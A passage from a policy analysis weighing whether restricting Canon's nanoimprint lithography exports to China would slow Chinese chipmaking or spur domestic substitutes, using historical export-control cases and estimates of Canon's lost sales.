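If a ban helps Chinese toolmakers by giving them customers, continued foreign sales might hold them back. @lithos_graphein goes furthest, expecting limited sales of ASML's immersion machines to block Chinese competitors "forever" because fabs and their existing supplier have already settled what a lithography tool must do.

Evidence from SMIC offers some support for the view that controls push China to build its own tools. SMIC is testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a company half owned by SiCarrier, probably for 28 nm chips. According to American Affairs, SMIC doesn't need the Chinese machine for the critical layers of its 7 nm chips because it has already bought enough scanners from ASML. This gives Yuliangsheng fewer opportunities to learn how to print the hardest layers.

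Differences between types of equipment also fit the idea that controls push China to build its own tools. Chinese firms have gained most in etching and deposition, where American suppliers lost important customers, and least in lithography, where ASML has kept selling. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that new Chinese fabs should support demand for equipment in 2027 and beyond, according to Zhang. But lithography is also much harder to copy. Allen cites an analysis by the research firm Bernstein suggesting that the complexity of each technology and its market predicts Chinese progress better than export controls do.

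Sales can also help local rivals. Before the 2022 controls, foreign toolmakers trained Chinese customers to get the most out of the machines, and sometimes did research for them. Parts from imported scanners went into the EUV prototype. And the government can override the fabs' preferences, as it does with the half-domestic rule. That rule applies mainly to older chips, for which fabs can still buy many foreign tools.

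Sales discourage a Chinese rival only if buyers also trust that the sales will continue. YMTC started looking for domestic suppliers while it could still buy American tools, because it thought the supply might stop. Allen concludes that no change in American policy would now persuade China to give up replacing foreign equipment. A promise to keep selling immersion machines might still reduce SMIC's interest in Yuliangsheng for a few years, but a promise to sell them forever would be hard to believe. Fedasiuk and Torres would object that, in the meantime, the same machines are making Huawei's AI chips.

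### A tool that no fab buys in volume

This argument applies poorly to nanoimprint, because Canon has no established position in Chinese fabs. The market barely exists, so selling China a few machines for trials would satisfy little demand. It could deprive Prinano of a test customer, which matters to a small company, but the Chinese government could pay a fab to test both companies' machines.

The same lack of demand weakens the push for China to build its own tools. When YMTC lost its American etching tools, it had production lines to keep running and needed replacements quickly. A ban on Canon's nanoimprint machine would not leave any Chinese processor line short of equipment or free a large group of engineers to work on a substitute. Chinese chipmakers want nanoimprint mainly because they can't buy EUV machines, and that would be true even if Canon could sell to them freely.

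State money is the most likely exception. American Affairs lists lithography equipment and resist among the most often mentioned priorities for the Big Fund's third phase, and a new foreign ban could help a nanoimprint company argue for a share of the money. Even a small award might help a start-up a lot.

The study of the 2007 rule allows a rough calculation. Suppose a ban raised research spending on Chinese nanoimprint by 49%, and the programme's chance of success rose in proportion. The earlier model gives imported tools a 4% chance of success. If the Chinese programme started with a 5% chance, the ban would raise that to about 7.5%, but China's overall chance would still be lower than the 8.8% it would have with imports. If the programme started with a 20% chance, the ban would backfire, raising China's overall chance from 23.2% to about 30%. The first case looks closer to the present,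 because extra money probably buys less progress than this assumes and Prinano says it isn't trying to compete in advanced processors.

A ban would probably push China harder to build its own tools if officials waited to impose it. Suppose a Chinese flash-memory maker built a production line around Canon's machines and Japan then cut off the supply. Prinano would gain a customer that urgently needed machines and whose engineers already knew how to run nanoimprint and how Canon's machine performed. If Japan banned sales before then, Prinano would have to find a willing fab and teach its engineers the process from the beginning.

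## What happened when other technologies were restricted early?

In the late 1990s, American politicians objected to Japanese companies joining a US research programme on EUV lithography, when the technology was far from ready for chip production. Nikon and Canon, then the leading lithography companies, never brought an EUV machine to market. American opposition may have contributed to their failure, but other troubles at both companies explain much of it. American restrictions on satellites and supercomputer processors achieved less, because the buyers soon found or built substitutes.

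### EUV and the Japanese toolmakers

Few people in 1997 would have picked EUV as the future of chipmaking. VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024) reports that a task force of SEMATECH, an American chip industry consortium, ranked it fourth that year among the possible successors to DUV, behind methods using X-rays, electrons and ions.

Japan also had its own expertise. Hiroo Kinoshita of NTT, the Japanese telephone company, presented an early form of the technique in 1986, though most of the audience doubted that he had made an image. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American government laboratory, then built on his work. Because Japan already had the basic idea, the United States could withhold only later results.

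When the US Energy Department ended its funding for EUV research, Intel, Motorola and AMD formed a company called EUV LLC to continue it, which agreed to pay $250 million to three of the department's national laboratories. Intel and its partners made chips, not lithography machines, so they needed toolmakers to turn the research into a product. Nikon had 50% of the world market for these machines, Canon 29% and ASML 10%, while American firms together had less than 10% (Schacht and McLoughlin, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*, a 1998 briefing for the US Congress). Intel invited all three foreign companies to take part (*Public-Private Chip Fight*, Government Executive, 1997).

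Ultratech Stepper, a small Californian toolmaker, lobbied against the plan. Its chief executive argued that foreign companies would get research that American taxpayers had funded. In October 1997 four members of Congress sent the Energy Secretary 23 questions about the deal, objecting that Nikon and ASML would gain "unprecedented access" to American defence laboratories (AIP's *Congressional Challenge to DOE/Intel CRADA; DOE Hearing* (1997)).

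The objectors had little support in the law, which directed the laboratories to prefer partners that would manufacture in the United States but did not exclude foreign companies. The Commerce Department then hosted a forum on a possible all-American consortium, which it hoped would help the country regain its lead in lithography. William Reinsch, who spoke for the department, later co-wrote the CSIS paper that criticised unilateral US controls.

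#### What the Japanese companies lost

Accounts differ on whether anyone turned the Japanese firms away. In July 1998, *Political Currents in EUV Technology* in Physics Today reported that Nikon had chosen to pull out to avoid a political fight. A former head of EUV LLC, quoted by VerWey, later wrote that the US government would have stopped the consortium from granting licenses to Japanese toolmakers. Hacker, in *How ASML took over the world*, says Japanese firms were "never allowed to join" and blames American fear of Japanese competition.

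These accounts may all be roughly right, since Nikon could have withdrawn because it expected a refusal. But none cites a formal decision, and the account from the time describes a withdrawal. Hacker also says the consortium initially barred ASML, which is hard to reconcile with the invitation in 1997. Physics Today described ASML as still part of the venture in mid-1998, and ASML's formal agreement with EUV LLC followed in 1999.

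Nikon and Canon were not members of the consortium, so they had no licence to its patents and know-how. They could still do their own EUV research and sell the resulting machines to anyone, including Intel. In 2001 the consortium began closer technical exchanges with its Japanese counterpart. Excluding the two companies was a much narrower restriction than a ban on exporting nanoimprint machines and the technology behind them.

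#### What they did next

Japan started a national EUV programme in 1998, with ten chipmakers, two toolmakers and a nine-year plan. Unlike the American consortium, it received direct government funding. It reported a prototype in 2002, and Japanese companies formed a second association that year to develop the optics and the complete machine. Yet by 2003 observers were describing Japan as trying to catch up. Canon had given up on EUV by 2009, and Nikon gave up in 2011.

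Japan and Europe were probably responding to the size of the American EUV effort more than to any denial of access. The Japanese programme began soon after the row in Washington, which might suggest that exclusion spurred it, but Europe also started a programme in 1998, even though the Americans had not excluded ASML.

#### Why they failed

ASML overtook its Japanese rivals before anyone sold an EUV machine. Its share of the lithography market rose from 14% in 1995 to about 30% in 2000 and more than 50% in 2002, according to Chuma's *Increasing Complexity and Limits of Organization in the Microlithography Industry*. For a while afterwards, Nikon and Canon's combined share was roughly equal to ASML's. Chuma attributes ASML's rise mainly to organisation. ASML divided its machines into modules that separate teams and outside suppliers could work on at the same time, which helped as the machines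 became too complicated for a few experts to understand. He thought Nikon still had better individual components.

The Japanese companies also backed the wrong technologies. Canon invested heavily in X-ray lithography until 2001, and Nikon worked on electron projection until 2005. Nikon also spent years on a 157 nm light source, which needed lenses made of a rare, brittle crystal. ASML closed its own electron-projection venture in 2001, and it turned to immersion lithography on the advice of a TSMC researcher. Immersion brought profits and customers that helped ASML afford EUV.

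Toolmakers were quoting $15–20 million per EUV machine in 2001, but ASML's first preproduction system cost $120 million in 2010. In 2012 ASML raised money by selling 23% of itself to Intel, Samsung and TSMC. Nikon had given up on EUV in 2011. Although American politicians had driven Nikon away, Intel, the largest American customer, bought $90 million of its bonds in 2003, partly to commit it to EUV.

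A licence from EUV LLC would not have solved the hardest problems. The consortium built the first full-scale prototype before it closed in 2004, but the industry still lacked defect-free masks and a light source that was bright and durable enough. In 2005 a conference speaker predicted that nobody would ever make money printing wafers with EUV. The first products with EUV-made chips did not reach customers until 2019.

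The exclusion probably still mattered somewhat, because it left ASML as the only large toolmaker with access to the laboratories' results. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the one established American toolmaker in the consortium, which was well placed to sell to Intel. If Nikon had received the same access in 1998, it might have kept competing for longer, though it would still have needed several billion dollars and customers willing to test its machines.

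#### An accidental chokepoint

The politicians who opposed Nikon wanted to protect American toolmakers, but they failed because the sale of Silicon Valley Group left the country without a major one. Still, the EUV chokepoint would be harder to maintain if Nikon had succeeded. In 2018 American officials had to persuade only the Dutch government to block the Chinese order. If there had also been a Japanese supplier, they would have needed both governments to refuse, each knowing that the other country's company might take the business.

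Washington also missed a chance to gain more direct control. According to VerWey, ASML promised in return for membership to buy 55% of the components for its EUV machines from American suppliers. Hacker says the promise covered only machines sold in the United States and that nobody enforced it. If ASML had kept the promise as VerWey describes it, American components would probably have made up the quarter of the machine's value needed for US control, a threshold they fell short of in 2018. Officials had considered who would profit from EUV but apparently gave much less thought to who they might later need to keep from getting it.

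### Satellites without American parts

Satellites were already a mature product when the United States tightened its export rules for them in 1999, so the case is little help in judging whether anyone can guess which technologies will work. It is more useful as evidence of how other suppliers respond to export controls.

Congress moved commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons, after two failed launches of American-built satellites on Chinese rockets. The satellite makers, Hughes and Loral, allegedly helped China find the causes, and members of Congress feared that the companies' advice would also improve Chinese missiles. ITAR also applied to American parts in foreign satellites, so a European company that used such parts needed American permission to launch from China.

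The French company Alcatel Space responded in 2002 by offering satellites it called "ITAR-free", meaning without parts covered by the American rules. A Chinese rocket launched one in April 2005. According to Via Satellite (2008), Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, planned another, Palapa-D, so that it could fly on a Chinese Long March rocket. Chinese operators also switched from satellites covered by American export rules to European ones, according to The Space Review.

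American manufacturers lost market share at the same time, though estimates vary with the measure:

| Source | US share before | US share after |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) |
| The Space Review | 83% (average before 1999) | 50% |
| Los Angeles Times | About 75% | 45% (2000) |

The first row comes from an earlier government study cited in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014). The last row comes from a study reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. The government study also estimated that lost foreign sales averaged $588 million a year between 2003 and 2006, which was only about 1% of American space revenue but 17% of the industry's foreign sales.

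Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, argues that people have blamed the rules for far too much of the fall in the American share. By 2009 the share was already returning to its earlier level, and in 2013 it reached 69%, the highest on record, while the strict rules still applied. The low years followed the collapse of the dot-com boom, which bankrupted the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar.

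The statistics also lag behind orders, because they record a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order. Customers therefore ordered many of the satellites in the 1996–98 figures in the early 1990s, when ITAR also applied. They had likewise ordered most of the satellites launched in 2000 before the 1999 rule, so a fall in 2000 could reflect that rule only if the study counted new orders.

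The American share might have been higher still without the rules, so the recovery doesn't show that they were harmless. In the 2014 survey, 223 organisations said that export controls had encouraged foreign companies to offer ITAR-free products. Companies that want looser rules have a reason to say this, but it fits what Alcatel did. The rules did not stop China from getting modern satellites. They most likely moved Chinese orders to Europe and had a modest effect on the American industry as a whole.

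Removing American parts was difficult. US investigators found that Thales's most successful ITAR-free satellite had contained American parts because several US suppliers had neglected to get licences. By 2013 Thales had dropped the line. When the United States relaxed its satellite rules in 2014, it kept the ban on China, so a satellite with even a trivial American component is still unavailable there.

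A Japanese toolmaker facing American controls would have the same motive as Alcatel to stop using American parts. Doing so would be harder than it was for Alcatel, because a single chip can make a machine subject to the foreign direct product rule. But Japan's exemption from that rule removes much of the motive. If the United States withdrew the exemption to pressure Japan over nanoimprint, Canon would have more reason to move work away from its American subsidiary.

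### Processors for Chinese supercomputers

In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put China's National University of Defense Technology and three supercomputing centres on the Entity List, saying that their machines appeared to support nuclear weapons work. It also refused Intel a licence to supply processors for an upgrade of China's Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. The processors were ordinary commercial products, so the control came after the technology had matured, but it has become a standard example of controls backfiring.

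The Sunway TaihuLight took first place in the world supercomputer ranking in June 2016. It ran the ranking's standard test at 93 petaflops (93 million billion calculations a second), nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2. It used about 41,000 processors, all designed in China.

The denial can't have caused much of this. Designing a new processor and building a machine around it takes several years, and only about 16 months passed between the listing and the ranking. A separate group had developed the Sunway processors, and an earlier Sunway machine with Chinese processors was already running in 2011. The Wuxi supercomputing centre that hosts TaihuLight was not on the 2015 list.

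Tianhe-2 is better evidence. Its builders replaced Intel's accelerator chips with a Chinese design called Matrix-2000 and finished the upgrade around the end of 2017, about two years later than planned. They presented the chip publicly in July 2015, so they must have started work on it before the denial. The control therefore seems to have delayed one machine by about two years and led its builders to use a chip they had been developing as a backup.

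China could do this because it needed relatively few processors and the state was paying. A government laboratory can also tolerate a chip that would fail commercially. TaihuLight reached only about 0.3% of its theoretical peak on a second test that, like many scientific programs, depends more on moving data through memory. The United States had withheld Intel's product but had not yet restricted most of the equipment and software that Chinese firms needed to make a replacement. Lithography machines are among the hardest items in that supply chain to replace, so success with processors is weak evidence that China could build its own version of Canon's machine.

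### Quantum computers and their refrigerators

The controls on quantum computers are the closest parallel to restricting nanoimprint, because these computers are still used mostly for research. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. With enough reliable qubits it could break widely used forms of encryption, but current machines make too many errors.

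In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added quantum computers to its control list, along with related equipment, software and technology. The controls start at 34 qubits, and the maximum error rate they cover rises with the number of qubits. A machine with 34 to 99 qubits needs a licence only if its basic two-qubit operation fails no more than once in 10,000 attempts, while for 100 to 199 qubits the limit is one failure in 1,000. Britain, France, Spain, Canada and the Netherlands adopted very similar thresholds at around the same time.

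Officials included error rates in the control on quantum computers, so it restricted machines that hardly anyone could yet build and did not cover most existing ones. Vendors could keep selling their current products. A nanoimprint entry that combined criteria for overlay and defects could work similarly, if officials could verify the defect rate.

The controls on refrigerators affect equipment that laboratories already use. Many quantum computers work only within a few hundredths of a degree of absolute zero, which requires a dilution refrigerator. The American rule covers refrigerators that can remove at least 600 microwatts of heat at a tenth of a degree above absolute zero for more than 48 hours. Leading suppliers include Bluefors of Finland and Oxford Instruments of Britain, so the United States needed European cooperation to make the control effective.

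Chinese groups had begun to replace these refrigerators before the rule. In 2021 the Institute of Physics in Beijing reported one that cooled to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, and Chinese companies, including Origin Quantum and QuantumCTek, have since offered their own. Origin Quantum launched a 72-qubit computer in January 2024. In early 2025 a team at the University of Science and Technology of China published results from Zuchongzhi 3.0, which has 105 qubits and an error rate of about 0.4% on two-qubit operations. That is about four times the highest error rate at which the American entry would apply to a machine of its size.

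This progress cannot be credited to the 2024 rule, because the United States had already put several Chinese quantum organisations on the Entity List in 2021 and May 2024, and the Chinese state had funded the field generously for years. The earlier listings may have pushed laboratories towards Chinese refrigerators, but some were already working on them before the listings. The progress also does not show that the controls failed, because Chinese laboratories might have advanced faster with unrestricted access to the best foreign equipment.

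Refrigerators are also easier to replace than production lithography tools. A laboratory needs only a few, and one that cools reliably is useful even if it costs more or needs more attention than a Finnish one. A Chinese nanoimprint machine might be good enough for research long before it met a fab's standards for overlay and defects.

### Two studies of restricted supply

Economists have measured how industries respond when outside events cut off supplies. Two studies from very different periods found that shortages encouraged production or invention.

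#### Napoleon's blockade

Réka Juhász's *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018) studies French cotton spinning during the Napoleonic Wars. Britain had mechanised spinning first, and French spinners struggled to compete with its cheap yarn. Napoleon then tried to close Europe to British goods. Smugglers still brought them in, but the war pushed their routes away from the northern coast and towards southern Europe. British yarn therefore became much more expensive to bring to northern France, while the south remained more exposed to British competition.

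Juhász compared mechanical spinning capacity across French regions before the blockade and near its end. Capacity grew more where the cost of trading with Britain had risen more. A region at the 75th percentile of cost increases was predicted to add more capacity per person than one at the 25th, and the difference was about as large as the average region's total capacity at the end of the blockade. Regions that gained capacity in this way still had more mechanised spinning decades later.

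This is strong evidence that losing foreign competition can establish an industry, because geography and war determined which regions lost that competition. But the blockade kept out British yarn, not a machine that French firms didn't know how to build. France already had some mechanised spinners, and people wanted cotton cloth whether or not British yarn was available. The nearest modern equivalent is the growth of Chinese etching companies after Chinese fabs lost American tools.

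#### China's rare-earth restrictions

*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Laura Alfaro, Harald Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) studies China's restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, lasers, catalysts and many electronic products. China mined nearly all of the world's supply in 2010. That year it cut its export quota by about 40%, and prices outside China soared.

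Alfaro and colleagues measured how heavily each industry depended on rare earths, directly and through its suppliers. They used a language model to identify rare-earth patents, and compared industries and countries before and after the restrictions. Outside China, innovation and exports increased in the industries that depended most on rare earths. They concluded that companies had found ways to use rare earths more efficiently.

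Those companies benefited by making better use of the material they could still get, without having to reproduce China's mines and refineries. Chinese chipmakers have done much the same with multi-patterning. A nanoimprint ban could encourage more work on multi-patterning or self-assembly, even if it did nothing for Chinese nanoimprint. That response would not show up in official statistics on Chinese toolmakers.

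The study also describes technologically leading companies with large businesses to protect. Rare-earth prices gave them an immediate reason to economise, but a nanoimprint ban would put no such pressure on Chinese chipmakers.

### What separates the cases

The cases differ in several ways that affect how well a denial works:

| Case | Maturity when restricted | Other suppliers | Demand in the target country | Difficulty of replacing it |
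|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV research, Japan | Laboratory | Japan's own programmes | Large chip industry | Very high |
| Satellites, China | Mature | European firms | Growing | Moderate |
| Processors, China | Mature | Chinese designers | A few state machines | Moderate |
| Quantum refrigerators, China | In laboratory use | European firms, then Chinese ones | State-funded laboratories | Moderate |
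| Nanoimprint, China | Trials in fabs | Chinese start-ups, less advanced | Weak for processors | High |

Other suppliers weaken an export control most when they already have a finished product. Chinese operators could replace an American satellite by ordering one from a European company. No other foreign supplier offers nanoimprint as accurate as Canon's, so a Japanese control should be more effective than the satellite rules were. An American control without Japan's participation would be much more like the satellite case.

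The effect of home market size is less obvious. China needed only tens of thousands of processors for TaihuLight, and the state could pay for them whatever they cost, but a lithography industry needs many repeat customers. Japan had a large chip industry in the 1990s and still couldn't sustain an EUV programme. However, Nikon and Canon had profitable older products to protect and faced competition from ASML, while a Chinese toolmaker might have long-term state backing and a captive market.

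Complexity probably explains most of the difference between processors and EUV machines. ASML relies on about 5,000 suppliers for its EUV machine and makes only about 15% of it in-house. Nanoimprint machines are simpler, so they should be easier for China to copy, though their templates may be nearly as hard to replace as parts of an EUV machine.

A technology's maturity affects both how well a restriction works and how much anyone can learn from it. Restricting a technology early gives the target less incentive to build its own, but the technology is also more likely to be one that would never have mattered. If the industry had adopted electron projection instead, the objections raised in 1997 would have had no effect on chipmaking, and nobody would now discuss Nikon's withdrawal.

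All these comparisons should be treated with caution because researchers write about denials when something visible follows, such as a record-breaking supercomputer or a collapse in market share. If a foreign team loses access to a component and quietly abandons its project, there may be no product, patent or press release to study. The famous cases are therefore likely to exaggerate how often denial backfires. The comparisons also leave out technologies that failed, for which a control would have brought costs and no benefit.

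A fairer test would track what happened to every item that governments put on their control lists while it was immature. The Wassenaar countries' lists would provide many candidates, including the EUV masks and electron-beam writers they added in the 2010s. Officials would know which licences they had refused, but they rarely publish the details. Without such a test, the best-documented cases are more useful for showing how a control can work or fail than for estimating the odds that a control on nanoimprint would succeed.

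## What would Canon and other toolmakers lose?

A ban on selling nanoimprint machines to China would cost Canon very little at first. The company sells few of them anywhere, and its chief executive said in 2023 that he didn't expect to be able to sell them in China. The loss would become serious only if the technology succeeded and Chinese fabs wanted to buy many machines. Canon earns its lithography money from older optical machines, so extending the controls to those would hurt it far more.

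### Canon's lithography business

Canon makes most of its money from printers and cameras. Its Industrial unit, which makes equipment for chip and display factories, had sales of ¥361.1 billion in 2025, or 8% of the group's total, with an operating margin of 17.3%, according to Canon's integrated report. In 2023 the unit's share was about 7.5%, and chip equipment alone must have accounted for less.

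Canon does not publish a separate margin for lithography. Its closest sales figure is for optical equipment, ¥256.4 billion (about $1.7 billion) in 2025, but this includes lithography machines for display panels.

Nearly all the chip machines Canon sells use one of two old light sources, i-line (365 nm) or KrF (248 nm). Chipmakers use them for the coarser layers of a chip and for packaging. The table compares the sales plan in Canon's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) with the forecast in Nikon's *Consolidated Financial and Business Data for the Third Quarter* (2026). Nikon's forecast also includes refurbished machines.

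| Type of chip lithography machine | Canon, 2026 plan | Nikon, year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| i-line (Nikon's figure includes some other types) | 157 | 21 |
| KrF | 70 | 3 |
| Dry DUV, 193 nm | None listed | 5 |
| Immersion DUV, 193 nm | None listed | 0 |
| Total | 227 | 29 |

Canon sold 92 of its 227 machines in the first half of the year, including the 44 reported in its *First Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). Demand from memory-chip makers is strong, and Canon expects to sell twice as many KrF machines in the second half as a year earlier. But display makers have put off buying equipment, so the Industrial unit's sales fell 10.7% in the first nine months and its margin dropped to about 14%. In October Canon cut the unit's sales forecast for the year to ¥338.6 billion, according to 日本時事新聞's *キヤノン1〜9月期、純利益12％増の2464億円 医療機器の部材不足で通期予想下げ* (2026).

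Canon's results don't give sales figures for nanoimprint, and its unit counts exclude the machines. Canon shipped more of them in June 2026 to customers evaluating the technology, and it hopes one will adopt it for mass production in 2027. Nanoimprint also matters to Canon's plan to raise the Industrial unit's sales to at least ¥600 billion by 2030. *絶対王者ASMLの牙城を崩すキヤノン／秘策は先端半導体装置「NIL」／開発に足掛け10年* (2026), an article in the Japanese business magazine FACTA, calls nanoimprint the test of whether Canon can achieve that increase.

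The results don't give China's share of lithography sales either. Canon has sold chip equipment there since the 1980s, and its customers in 2022 included SMIC, YMTC and the display maker BOE, according to TechNode (2022). Other toolmakers' figures offer a rough guide. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China, while SCREEN, a Japanese maker of wafer-cleaning machines, made 39% of its sales there in a recent period, according to Quartr's *SCREEN Holdings (7735) Q3 2026 earnings summary*.

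### What Canon's chief executive said about China

Fujio Mitarai, then Canon's president and chief executive, discussed the new machine with Bloomberg in Tokyo on 30 October 2023, a few weeks after it went on sale. The Japan Times (2023) carried the opening of the interview, and a reader copied most of the rest into the comments under Slashdot's *Canon's Advanced Chip Machines To Cost a Fraction of ASML's Best* (2023).

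Mitarai said he understood that Japan banned exports of anything beyond 14 nm technology, "so I don't think we'll be able to sell". This was more tentative than the confirmation TrendForce later reported. Bloomberg noted that Japan's newly expanded rules did not name nanoimprint, and an economy ministry official declined to say how the rules would apply to a particular product.

If Canon's plans still reflect Mitarai's expectation, its sales targets already assume no Chinese buyers, and a formal ban would remove only the chance of a licence. Keeping nanoimprint out of China would cost just as much, but Canon would already be bearing most of that cost before the ban.

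Mitarai also said the price would have "one digit less" than ASML's EUV machines, though Canon had not made a final decision. Canon still hadn't disclosed a price when TrendForce reported a later interview with Kazunori Iwamoto, another Canon executive. He estimated that one imprint step could sometimes cost half as much as the same step with conventional equipment.

### An estimate of the lost sales

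Without published prices or sales, any estimate depends on assumptions. This one uses three:

- **Price.** EUV machines cost $150 million to $400 million, so one digit less suggests $15 million to $40 million. This is assumed to buy a cluster of four imprint units, which fits SemiAnalysis's estimate that a cluster costs a tenth as much as an EUV machine.
- **Volume.** China would buy between one and twelve clusters a year. A fab that processed 30,000 wafers a month and stamped ten layers on each would need about six clusters, if they ran 70% of the time at 100 wafers an hour. Twelve a year would therefore equip two such fabs every year.
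- **Profit.** Nanoimprint would earn the Industrial unit's 2025 margin of 17.3%. A new product would probably earn less.

At ¥155 to the dollar, the rate Canon assumes for late 2026, the results are:

| | Trials only | First production | Wide adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters sold to China each year | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Price of a cluster | $15 million | $25 million | $40 million |
| Yearly sales | ¥2.3 billion | ¥15.5 billion | ¥74 billion |
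| Compared with Canon's 2025 optical-equipment sales | 0.9% | 6% | 29% |
| Compared with Canon's 2025 group sales | 0.05% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Yearly operating profit | ¥0.4 billion | ¥2.7 billion | ¥12.9 billion |

The first column is the most realistic for the next few years, since even Kioxia, Canon's long-standing partner, is still testing the machine. A ban could also cost DNP some template sales. The four clusters in the middle column contain 16 imprint units, which would use about 1,800 templates a year if they ran nonstop and each template lasted as long as Canon says. DNP would then take in about $18 million a year for every $10,000 it charged per template, unless the Chinese fab made its own copies.

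Canon could replace some of the lost sales, because demand for its other machines is growing faster than it can build them. Canon says more lithography capacity is urgently needed, and it is opening a new factory in Utsunomiya, north of Tokyo. Engineers who would have installed nanoimprint machines in China could work on KrF machines for memory makers instead.

#### Compared with development spending

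Canon has worked on nanoimprint since at least 2014, when it bought the American company that became its subsidiary, but its financial results don't show how much it has spent. If it spends ¥10 billion a year, profits from China would cover about a quarter of that in the middle case and all of it in the wide-adoption case. So China could make a real difference to whether nanoimprint pays for its own development, but only after Chinese fabs start using it in production.

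The Japanese government could afford to make up the loss in the middle case. It has approved up to ¥11.1 billion of aid towards a ¥33.3 billion expansion of Canon's i-line and KrF production, according to the economy ministry's summary, *供給確保計画の概要* (2025). That aid equals about four years of the lost profit.

Canon would lose a lot only if Chinese fabs could make good use of its machines, and the benefit of the ban depends on the same thing. If the fabs used the machines to make AI processors, which the ban is meant to prevent, the harm to the allies would probably be far larger than Canon's loss of ¥12.9 billion (about $83 million) a year. The case for the ban is weaker if the fabs would mostly make flash memory or optical parts, because Canon would lose the same money and the allies would gain much less security.

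#### If the control spread to older machines

Canon has much more to lose on its optical machines. If China buys 30% of them, roughly midway between the shares for ASML and SCREEN, a complete ban would cost Canon about ¥77 billion a year, five times the middle estimate for nanoimprint. The MATCH Act defines chipmaking equipment broadly and could block some of these sales. Chinese retaliation against Japan could also put them at risk.

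### Learning from early customers

Besides sales, a toolmaker would lose what it learns when Chinese fabs run its machines. If the most willing customer is Chinese, a ban could slow the technology's development for chipmakers everywhere.

This loss looks small for memory chips. Canon says several existing customers are checking whether the process is ready for mass production. They are using their own wafers under conditions that imitate a production line. A Chinese memory maker would mostly run into the same problems they do.

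YMTC would be the obvious Chinese customer, because it makes flash memory and already owns Canon equipment. But it is trying to replace its foreign tools, so it is unlikely to be a long-term buyer. It might buy one machine to study and still refuse to build a factory around it. It would also have little reason to share its results with a supplier that works with Kioxia.

A ban could deprive Canon of more knowledge about processors. Companies such as TSMC already have EUV machines and can wait to adopt nanoimprint, while SMIC might use it in production years before anyone else.

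Toolmakers learn much more from production than from trials. Suppose a trial machine processes 100 wafers a day, or about 36,000 a year. An imprint unit running nonstop would process about 220,000 a year, roughly six times as many. Canon could therefore learn more from one Chinese production customer than from several cautious customers running trials elsewhere. If Kioxia adopts the machine in 2027, Canon will get much of this experience anyway, though mostly on the repetitive patterns of memory chips.

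Smaller chipmakers outside China might lose the most from slower progress on processors. Mitarai hoped the nanoimprint machine would let companies that can't afford EUV make advanced chips and let contract manufacturers make small batches. But the experience that made nanoimprint useful to these companies would also make SMIC better at using it. The allies can't easily help them without also helping SMIC, unless a chipmaker outside China agrees to be the first to try nanoimprint on processors.

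A lithography company may have few orders to learn from. Nikon sold three immersion machines in the year to March 2025 and expected to sell none the following year, though Nikon (2026) forecast a recovery in chip lithography after that. When sales are this low, one customer can provide much of a year's feedback as well as revenue.

### Smaller vendors

Canon can absorb the loss of a minor product, but some of its competitors depend more on such tools. EV Group in Austria and SÜSS MicroTec in Germany sell imprint machines for optical parts and sensors, alongside other equipment. Raith, also in Germany, sells electron-beam writers, largely to research laboratories. None of these machines can make leading-edge processors in volume.

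A hypothetical vendor with $50 million in yearly sales, 30% of them in China, would lose $15 million in yearly sales under a complete ban. That is less than the price of one Canon cluster at the middle estimate, but it might exceed the vendor's entire profit. Licensing delays would also hurt the vendor more than they would hurt Canon, because one postponed order could spoil its results for the year and it would have to pay export lawyers out of a much smaller income.

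The wording of the control matters more to small vendors than to Canon. A simple press for optical parts would usually be too inaccurate to be covered by the American entries from 2024, but it could fall under the older entry, which has no overlay threshold. If officials started refusing civilian sales under that entry, small vendors could lose much of their Chinese business.

Such a refusal would also achieve little, because Prinano and Tianren Weina already sell imprint machines for optical and photonic products in China. They could take over the customers and use the income to work on chips that are harder to make. A broad control on simple machines would therefore do little to block China and would give it a fairly strong push to develop its own tools.

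### What happened to toolmakers after 2022

Some companies expected the earlier controls to hurt. Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chip equipment, was seriously concerned about the American measures of 2022, after a year in which China had provided more than a quarter of its sales, according to Asia Times. Kyocera, which makes 70% of the ceramic components in chipmaking tools, cut its profit forecast by 31% in early 2023 and partly blamed the American controls (Fortune (2023)). Japan's industry minister, however, told reporters that his own government's controls would have a "limited" effect on companies (Taipei Times (2023)).

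The minister was closer to the truth for the first few years. Sales at Canon's Industrial unit fell from ¥329.2 billion in 2022 to ¥314.7 billion in 2023, then rose to ¥351.7 billion in 2024 and ¥361.1 billion in 2025. The unit's margin rose in both 2023 and 2024. Lim (2023) reported in *Japan’s chipmaking companies can’t quit the China chip market* that by December 2023, Japanese toolmakers were seeing Chinese interest in their older equipment. ASML's Chinese orders for older immersion machines also rose sharply.

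The losses that pessimists predicted may have come later than they expected. *Japan's Semiconductor Equipment Sector Confronts Revenue Challenges from Export Restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that Tokyo Electron's quarterly sales in China fell from ¥279.4 billion to ¥175.5 billion, and that the Japanese industry's sales there fell 10%. Miller blames export controls, but orders might have fallen even without new restrictions, because Chinese stockpiling had ended and the half-domestic rule was in place.

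Revenues alone can't show how much the controls cost toolmakers, because spending on AI chips was raising demand for equipment at the same time. Toolmakers might have earned even more without the controls. They also did well partly because the controls let them keep selling slightly older machines to China. Canon has no older nanoimprint machine to sell in China, so a ban would end its nanoimprint sales there.

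## Would Japan go along, and at what cost?

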